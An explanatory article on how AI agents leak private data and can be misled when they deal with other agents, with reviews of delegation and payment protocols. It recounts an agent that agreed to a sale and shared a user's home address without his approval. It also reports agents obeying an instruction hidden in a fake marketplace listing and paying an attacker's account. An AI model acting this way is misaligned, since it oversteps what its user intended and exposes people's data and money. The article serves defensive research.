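In September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, asked Muse to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to an Associated Press account published by KSL, Muse agreed to a sale without Robb's knowledge and gave the buyer his home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, though Robb wasn't there.

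Although the recipient was a person rather than another agent, the case shows how a permission granted once to save time can allow more than the user intended. Robb had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", and the reply template included his pickup address, according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*. He expected Muse to check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer, but it sent the template to everyone who made an offer.

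A standing permission spares the user an interruption for each buyer, but it also means the user doesn't see who is asking. Robb's permission covered replies to buyers in general, but he meant it to apply only after he had agreed to sell. A narrower setting could have released the address only after Robb himself accepted an offer, which would have required one approval per sale. A security check that only enforced his settings would have let the messages through.

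For another item, Muse suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum price, an error that Meta acknowledged. If two agents bargain, a seller's minimum is private information too.

An agent may keep data it has already copied after a user withdraws permission. Claire Vo, an Instinct user, said that she disconnected her Google account at 11 a.m. and still received a summary of her emails at 2 p.m., because Instinct had kept earlier messages. Al Bayan reports that the privacy policy of 17 November commits Instinct to stop keeping and using Google Workspace data once a user disconnects, unless the law requires otherwise. Instinct may keep data from other services until the user asks for it to be deleted.

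### Fixed limits or social judgement

Hylak says developers today protect data with ordinary code outside the model. When an agent looks up a user's emails, this code restricts the search to that user's account, and nothing in a message can remove the restriction. Hylak considers this protection essential now but doesn't expect it to scale to agents that answer other people's agents, because users would face endless permission requests and eventually switch all the requests off.

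In one of Hylak's examples, a roommate's agent queries his agent to find out whether he recently bought dish soap through DoorDash, a delivery service. His agent needs access to his order history to answer, but that access would also let it answer a question about the most embarrassing thing he has ever bought. He therefore predicts that protection will move into the model, perhaps with many safety classifiers, and that agents will have to understand the social rules around surprise parties or the boundary between work and private life.

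In this case, though, software could limit what the user's agent reveals. A developer could give outside agents a function that says only whether the user has bought an item on a fixed list of household supplies in the past month. Outside agents couldn't use it to find out about an embarrassing purchase, however they worded the question. But somebody has to write the list, and friends and relatives ask each other far more kinds of question than a developer can anticipate. Hylak's argument about how much fixed rules can cover is convincing, but it doesn't show that they are useless where they apply.

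*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) proposes a system that enforces rules between personal agents. Each message has an envelope that lists the sender, the recipients and a scope. In the paper's example, the scope records that the user has opted in and sets a time limit. A gateway, which is ordinary software outside the model, checks the sender's credentials and the message's format before delivery.

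The time limit would prevent a permission from lasting forever, as Robb's did. The consent field is less useful because, in the example, it records that a user agreed but not which facts the agreement covers. To keep out a home address, the message format would have to have no field for one, and a free-text field could still let it in. LLM-X also requires consent for each negotiation, so users would again face the requests that Hylak expects people to switch off.

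Lorenzoni and colleagues tested the system for speed and stability, with up to 12 scripted programs in place of language models. Over 12 hours, the average delay was about 6 milliseconds. Such checks therefore seem to add little delay, but the tests don't show whether the checks stop private information from leaking.

### How much agents disclose

Hylak's alternative depends on models having good judgement about what to share. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested this judgement with 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive facts, and the task required only three of them. To schedule an appointment, for example, an agent needs a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. A coordinator and a worker carried out each task, and a run counted as a leak if at least one unnecessary fact appeared.

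The benchmark can monitor seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, shared memory, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, logs, and saved files. The main results cover the first three, in 4,979 runs on five models. Private information leaked through messages between agents in 68.8% of runs, through shared memory in 46.7%, and through final outputs in 27.2%. In 41.7% of runs, it leaked through a message or shared memory but not the final output, so checking only the output would have missed the leak. Message leaks ranged from 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% with Mistral Large.

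Attacks hardly changed the leak rate: messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and in 66.3% with the strongest kind. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks, also without attacks, the rate was 28% to 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks, but their own breakdown contradicts this, so the rates must depend heavily on some other part of the set-up. The two agents also belonged to the same system, so a leak means that one agent gave the other more information than it needed. That is less serious than a disclosure to another person's agent.

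A separate set of scenarios without attacks compared several defences:

| Defence | Runs with a leak in the final output | Runs with a leak in messages or memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for the agents | 22% | 28% |
| Filter on the final output | 1% | 31% |

The output filter did not protect internal messages because they did not pass through it. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built an interceptor that removed unnecessary facts from messages and memory before delivery. In 120 scenarios, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. This is good evidence for enforcing limits outside the model. But the interceptor relied on a list of permitted facts that experts helped prepare for each scenario, and no such list exists for everything a sister might ask.

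*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of two people's agents exchanging information. The researchers gave each of two agents the memories of a different invented person, averaging 147 facts each. One agent then contacted the other for a purpose such as negotiating with a landlord. They paired each of ten people with the other nine across 49 tasks, producing 4,410 conversations. They measured the share of the inappropriate facts that the first agent disclosed, so their percentages look much smaller than AgentLeak's. If 100 facts were inappropriate for a task, a 5% rate would mean five disclosures in one conversation.

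Models that shared more of what the task required also leaked more. Qwen3-4B-Instruct shared 39.8% of the necessary facts and leaked 3.6% of the inappropriate ones, while Llama-3.1-8B shared 25.7% and leaked 0.9%. Longer conversations raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's leakage from 1.6% after one turn to 4.9% after six, but made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B-Thinking's.

Sharma and colleagues report that telling agents to consider the context before sharing anything cut leakage by 61% on average. The reductions they report for individual models in six-turn conversations are smaller. Leakage fell from 4.9% to 2.8% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 2.4% to 2.0% for Qwen3-8B-Thinking, and it stayed at about 0.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another instruction, which stressed that the task had to succeed, raised leakage by 39% on average, even though it also told the agents not to share private information.

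A model can also leak more private information when its instructions describe the recipient as an AI agent rather than a person. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), by the three researchers who built AgentLeak, tested this by changing one sentence in the instructions. With plain text, leaks rose from 83.3% to 94.8% when the recipient was an agent. In a structured format they barely changed (82.6% and 83.1%), which suggests that the typed records some developers use to save tokens may also help privacy. The high rates come from scenarios designed to provoke disclosure, and ordinary requests produced leaks in 12% of cases. The cause is uncertain. GPT-4o disclosed almost as much to a human engineer as to an agent, and the effect did not hold up in a controlled test on Llama 3.3 70B.

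More detailed instructions can backfire. *AgentSocialBench* (2026) tested agents serving different people in a social network and found that teaching them how to describe sensitive information in general terms made them discuss it more.

The models in AgentLeak date from 2024, and Sharma and colleagues tested only open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models behind Muse and Dots may have better judgement, but a company should measure that judgement before relying on it.

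### One agent or several

Hylak also thinks several specialised agents are probably safer than one connected to everything. An agent that helps with somebody's mental health needs a lot of personal background, but it doesn't need to be able to email a co-worker.

AgentLeak only partly supports this. Final outputs leaked private information in 43.2% of runs when one agent did the whole job and in 27.2% when two agents shared it. But with messages and memory included, the two-agent system leaked in 68.9% of runs. Giving the agents separate roles also did little to reduce internal leaks.

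So the benefit depends on what the specialised agents can tell each other. If the mental-health agent can send free text to the email agent, a diagnosis could still reach a co-worker through the email agent. The developer could instead let the mental-health agent send only a day and a time to the calendar agent, which is enough to keep an hour free on Thursday.

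## Proving who sent a message and on whose authority

A calendar agent that receives only a day and a time still has to know who sent them and whether that sender may fill the hour. A mistake there costs somebody an appointment, but when agents buy things, the same mistake costs money. Take a user who tells a shopping agent to spend at most $200 on a keyboard. The shopping agent asks a second agent to search for one, and a seller's agent answers with a price and a request for payment. Each party has something to prove:

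| Party | What it must be able to prove | Who needs the proof |
|---|---|---|
| User | That they approved one keyboard for at most $200 | Seller, payment company |
| Shopping agent | That the user's approval names it and covers this order | Seller, payment company |
| Search agent | That it is the agent the shopping agent hired, and that nobody has changed its results | Shopping agent |
| Seller's agent | That it acts for the shop, and that the price and the account to pay are the shop's own | Shopping agent, payment company |
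| Payment company | That it paid the right account, and only once | User, seller |

If the approval works like a password, anyone who copies it can use it. The search agent could buy something for itself, or the seller could submit a $200 approval twice and collect $400. If nobody can detect alterations, a relay could raise the limit to $2,000 or replace the shop's account number with its own. An approval that says only "Buy what I need", with no limit or end date, can be misused without forgery. The agent could pay $900 for a keyboard next year, and the seller could produce a genuine approval for it.

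### A permission that narrows at each handoff

A password shows only that the sender knows it, while a signed statement can also define what the sender may do. For the keyboard, the user's software would sign the first of these statements and the shopping agent would sign the second:

| Field | User to shopping agent | Shopping agent to search agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The user | The user |
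| Agent | The shopping agent's public key | The search agent's public key |
| Action | Search, and buy one keyboard | Search |
| Limit | $200 | $0.50 in search fees |
| Recipient | Search services and shops on a list | Search services on that list |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today | In ten minutes |

A search service that receives a query checks both signatures, and checks that the key behind the second signature is the one named in the first statement. It then compares the statements, because a handoff may only narrow a permission:

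$$A_{\text{new}} \subseteq A_{\text{old}}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} \le L_{\text{old}}, \qquad T_{\text{new}} \le T_{\text{old}}$$

where *A* is the set of permitted actions and recipients, *L* the spending limit and *T* the expiry time. If the search agent passed on a permission to buy, the comparison would fail. It can't edit the user's statement either, because that would invalidate the signature.

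Prakash (2026) built most of this into AIP, open-source software for A2A, MCP and ordinary web requests. Prakash cites a Knostic scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which authenticated their callers. With AIP, each agent adds a signed block to the user's original one and must give a reason for the handoff. The user's block also limits the number of handoffs, to three by default. An agent that finishes a job can add a block recording the result and the cost, but this is only the agent's own account.

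Prakash tested AIP against six attacks, 100 times each, and it rejected every attempt. Ordinary signed tokens also stopped four of the six. The other two attacks broke rules that ordinary tokens don't have, the cap on handoffs and the requirement to give a reason.

AIP's spending limit applies to each token separately, and the software that checks tokens keeps no running total. If a shopping agent gave two helpers tokens with a $200 limit each, they could spend $400 between them without either exceeding its limit. Someone who copies a token may also be able to reuse it until it expires, unless the connection has its own protection against replay.

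The user might also change their mind and want to revoke a permission. One way is to add it to a list of cancelled permissions that every recipient checks before acting. The list must always be reachable, and a seller that skips the check will still accept a cancelled order. The alternative is to let permissions expire quickly. AIP relies mainly on this, with lifetimes under an hour, and Prakash leaves a full revocation system to a later version. A thief who steals a 30-minute token five minutes after it is issued could use it for another 25 minutes.

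### How AP2 authorizes a purchase

Payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). AP2, which is available as an extension of A2A, lets an agent present evidence of the user's consent instead. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards, as it announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. Version 0.2 added support for purchases made while the user is absent, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

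AP2 calls its signed statements mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that each mandate starts as open, with the user's constraints, and becomes closed when it authorizes a specific amount for a finished order. When the user is absent, the keyboard purchase would go roughly like this:

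1. The user signs open mandates for a keyboard costing at most $200. These also contain the shopping agent's public key, and Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* adds that they should expire as soon as the job allows.
2. The shop signs the finished order, say one keyboard at $180.
3. The shopping agent signs closed mandates with its own key. AP2's specification ties the closed Checkout Mandate to the shop's signed order by a hash of the order.
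4. The verifying parties check the agent's closed mandates against every constraint in the user's open ones. The shop accepts or rejects the order and must return a receipt.

AP2 does not move the money, which travels through whatever payment system the user has chosen.

A thief who copies the open mandates can't close them without the shopping agent's private key. Nobody can raise the price afterwards, because the hash would no longer match. The search agent holds no mandate, so it can't buy anything. But a user can still make a mandate too broad. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents, mandates are also active only if the shop and the agent's platform both offer them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. A user who wants this protection needs an agent that refuses to buy from shops that don't offer mandates.

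### Attacks on software that lets agents pay

A well-designed protocol can still run on faulty software. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 33 findings from July. Eleven are in CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and pays them in cryptocurrency. Another eight are in Fetch.ai's uAgents framework, and fourteen are in the sample code for AP2 0.2.0. One of the 33 combines three others. Louck calls these attacks structural because they don't depend on persuading a model, so a better model would not prevent them.

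| Weakness | Findings | Possible effect on the keyboard purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Software accepts listings or addresses without checking their origin | 3 | The search agent returns a false shop |
| Software takes payment or identity details from an unverified source | 3 | The $180 goes to an attacker's account |
| Secrets appear where others can read them | 4 | An attacker poses as the shopping agent |
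| A second request can slip in between a check and the action | 9 | Two orders use the same approval |
| Software doesn't enforce what a caller may do | 13 | A stranger completes a checkout |

In one live test, CoralOS requested payment details for a hired agent from a rogue server and accepted the attacker's account without verifying it. The test stopped before money moved. Encryption would not have helped, since the rogue server was the intended recipient of the request.

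Another experiment shows how an approval can be used twice even if nobody forges it. This double spending never occurred when one process handled all the requests. With two processes, it occurred in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on how long the software waited between checking an approval and marking it as used. When the two requests were synchronised, it occurred every time.

Louck turned the attacks into a benchmark called AIP-Bench, which is unrelated to Prakash's AIP. It scores each attack by a fixed rule, such as whether the attacker's account number appears in the payment request. Every structural attack measured against running software succeeded. But an attack of this kind usually works every time or not at all, so the 100% success rate confirms that the weaknesses were real but doesn't measure how many commerce platforms have them.

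The evidence on AP2 is weaker. Louck established thirteen of its fourteen faults only by analysing the code, and also demonstrated the other one live. The code is a reference sample, not a payment company's service. Three of the faults don't occur in the Go version, and eight affect both versions or code they share. Louck argues that the last three come from the specification itself, including a failure to enforce limits on who may be paid. That claim conflicts with Eco, which describes a check of every constraint. Louck also refers to Intent, Cart and Payment mandates, which don't match the open and closed mandates of version 0.2, so these three faults should be checked against the current specification. Google's bug-reward programme declined the AP2 reports, and the CoralOS and Fetch.ai teams had not responded when Louck wrote the paper.

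The success of one CoralOS attack depends partly on the model. A false marketplace listing always reached the agent, but the attack succeeded only if the agent followed the instruction hidden in the listing and chose the attacker's account. In 180 trials per model, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash always did so, GPT-4o did so in 68% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

Louck's proposed defence, PCAT, is a separate program that sits between agents and the services they use. It checks signatures on listings, ties payment accounts to verified identities, blocks unauthorized calls and makes sure each approval works only once. In the main evaluation it stopped nine of ten attacks and only warned about the tenth, in which a secret appears in a web address. It let through all 10,000 harmless requests.

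That evaluation covers less than the taxonomy. Fourteen of the 33 findings, including the missing limit on payees, lie outside the traffic PCAT can inspect. PCAT also depends on marketplaces signing their listings. Without an identity lookup service, it logs unverified payment accounts but lets them through.

### When a relay carries the message

PCAT has to read the messages it checks, so whoever runs it must be trustworthy too. The same is true of any relay that handles messages in plain text. Because TLS protects each connection separately, a relay between the shopping agent and the seller could change the account number without either agent noticing.

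SLIM (Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging) addresses this with a layer beneath A2A. According to AGNTCY, which publishes it as open-source software, agents register with a network of routing nodes, so those behind a firewall can receive messages without exposing a server to the internet. The nodes forward each message by its address, which names an organisation, a service and, if necessary, a particular agent. The nodes can't read the content if the agents encrypt it using Messaging Layer Security (MLS).

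In MLS, group members share a secret from which they derive their message keys. When an agent joins or leaves, the members replace the secret, so a removed agent can't read later messages and a new one can't read earlier ones. MLS arranges the members' keys in a tree, so a change in a group of 1,000 typically requires about ten new keys instead of a separate exchange with each of the other 999 members.

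Every group member can read whatever the group receives, so the shopping agent should talk to the search agent and the seller in separate sessions. Routing nodes can still see who writes to whom, and they can delay or drop messages. Developers also have to turn MLS on, and A2A over SLIM so far supports only conversations between two agents. End-to-end encryption also prevents a checker such as PCAT from inspecting traffic in the middle, so the checker would have to run at one of the ends.

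### Gaps in existing protocols and InterSAGE's four layers

In *Security Analysis of Multi-agents Secured Communication and Limitations of Existing Protocols*, Zhang (2026) identifies gaps that include relays with too much power. The January document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the IETF, which develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and its first version was set to expire on 20 July 2026. It analyses TLS, ordinary web protocols, the messaging protocol MQTT, A2A and AutoGen, but reports no tests.

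Zhang finds that these systems tie identity to fairly stable things such as servers and user accounts. An agent, however, may exist for only a few minutes and act for another agent, which acts for a person. The systems also don't protect the context of a task as it passes through several agents. A2A 1.0, which came out after the draft, did not fix this.

The remaining gap is that the protocols give two agents no standard way to agree beforehand on how much computation a request can use. A stranger could send the search agent one short question that looks legitimate but makes it compare 10,000 products, at a high cost to its owner.

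Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a set of four layers that would run alongside A2A or MCP:

- **Identity.** A central registry signs a card for each agent. The card ties the agent's key and its maximum permissions to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. A separate program, the kernel, holds the private key so that a hijacked agent can't copy it.
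- **Discovery.** Every skill or tool an agent advertises comes with a signed credential. A client checks who issued it, whether it names this agent, whether the skill fits within the agent's permissions, and whether the credential is still valid.
- **Trust negotiation.** Each agent's kernel signs a fresh random number to prove that it holds the right key. The two sides then work out what the session allows. This layer also handles delegation, and revoking an agent's card cancels the cards of all the agents it created.
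- **Accountability.** The kernel signs a record of each action. Each record contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old record breaks the chain.

For a session between agents *A* and *B*, the permissions are

$$S_{\text{session}} = P \cap S_A \cap S_B$$

where *S_A* and *S_B* are the two agents' maximum permissions and *P* is what the responding agent's own policy allows. Nobody can gain a permission this way. The formula fits a purchase awkwardly, though, because the shopping agent has permission to pay and the seller's agent has permission to collect. If their lists have nothing in common, the session allows nothing. Both cards would need a shared entry, such as "take part in a sale".

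Zou and colleagues describe InterSAGE as a positioning paper and leave formal proofs, speed tests, implementation details and simulated attacks to later work. A follow-up, *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), explains the kernel more fully but also leaves speed and security tests to later work. InterSAGE is therefore still a design, and its claims to hold up when an attacker steals an operator's credentials or somebody misconfigures a policy are untested. Its best-supported part is the rule that delegation can only narrow authority, because a similar rule works in practice in Prakash's software.

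The design also relies heavily on the registry's key staying secret and on the kernel's operator being honest. Anyone who stole the key could create valid cards for false agents, which the researchers acknowledge would be catastrophic. An operator who controls the kernel could rewrite the whole record and sign it again, unless somebody else keeps a copy or a public service timestamps it.

### What the proofs cost

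In Prakash's test of a complete handoff, both agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are averages over ten runs on one machine:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Creating and signing the first authorization | 0.4 ms |
| Adding the signed delegation | 0.5 ms |
| Verifying the chain | 1.5 ms |
| First agent's model call | 1,020 ms |
| Second agent's model call | 1,727 ms |

All the signature operations together took less than a thousandth of the total time. Other measurements are similar or smaller. In a separate test, verifying a chain with five handoffs took less than a millisecond, and Louck's PCAT checked the signature on a listing in 0.21 milliseconds.

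No equally precise figure is available for encryption with MLS. AGNTCY reports only that messages arrive in under a second with MLS switched on, and that time covers the whole journey, not just encryption. A processor that encrypts one gigabyte per second can be roughly estimated to need two microseconds for a two-kilobyte message, though setting up a session or changing a group's members takes longer. The delay from encryption becomes noticeable mainly for very large messages, such as the caches that some agents share.

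Prakash's test did not include a real network. If a seller had to fetch a public key and then check a list of revoked permissions, at perhaps 50 milliseconds each, the handoff would take about 4% longer. The seller could avoid the first lookup by storing the key. It could also store the list, but it might then accept a permission that the user had just revoked.

People's time is a much larger expense. Somebody has to decide what each agent may do, replace its keys before they expire, and cancel them when an employee leaves or a laptop disappears. In AgentKernel, Zou and colleagues leave open who should write an agent's permissions, how to check that a tool does only what its description claims, and whose rules apply when two companies disagree. A company that replaces the key for each of its 200 agents every quarter needs 800 new keys a year. Software can handle most of the replacements,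 but a person has to decide whether the agent that orders office supplies should also be able to pay invoices.

Extending a permission from an hour to a year, or from one shop to all shops, would save some of this work, but it would also let anyone who stole the permission do more with it.

### A trusted sender can still make a bad purchase

Even if every signature on the keyboard order is valid and the user has set a precise limit, the shopping agent could read a hostile review while comparing shops that steers it towards a shop selling broken keyboards for $199. The agent would still be the one the user authorized and would still have permission to pay, but its judgement would be less reliable.

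In *SoK*, a structured review of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) divide an agent's work into what it believes, what it intends and what it has permission to do. An agent's beliefs and intentions change as it reads, while its permissions usually stay as they were when it logged in. Shi and colleagues call this the trust-authorization mismatch, and find that existing defences concentrate on beliefs and intentions and neglect permissions. That finding is hard to weigh because they give the number of papers they surveyed as more than 200 in one place, 87 in another and 81 in a third.

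They propose to let an action go ahead without asking anyone only if

$$\frac{T_B \times T_I}{R} \ge \theta$$

where *T_B* is the trust in the agent's beliefs, *T_I* the trust in its intention, *R* the risk of the action and *θ* a safety threshold. Below this threshold the system asks the user, and below a second, lower one it refuses. With made-up numbers, an agent that has read only reliable pages might score 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.62 and be free to pay. After it reads a stranger's review, *T_B* might fall to 0.4 and the score to 0.72, which is low enough to block the payment if the lower threshold is 1.

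The numbers are hard to determine. If a model estimates how far to trust its own beliefs, the hostile review can influence that estimate too. Ordinary software could set *T_B* based on where the text came from, but then almost any shopping task would lower it, because strangers write most product pages and reviews.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will break its rules. Such a program could be used to solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program will ever stop, and this is known to be impossible. They conclude that fixed permissions can't govern agents, but payment software can refuse payments over a fixed limit without predicting an agent's behaviour. If the software enforces a limit of $200 across all the agent's payments, the user can lose no more than that, even if the agent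 acts on false information.

The limit can't distinguish a good $199 keyboard from a broken one. To help catch a bad purchase, the payment software could ask the user to confirm any order from a shop they haven't used before. The user would then have to look at the shop and the price, which is part of the work they had hoped to hand over.
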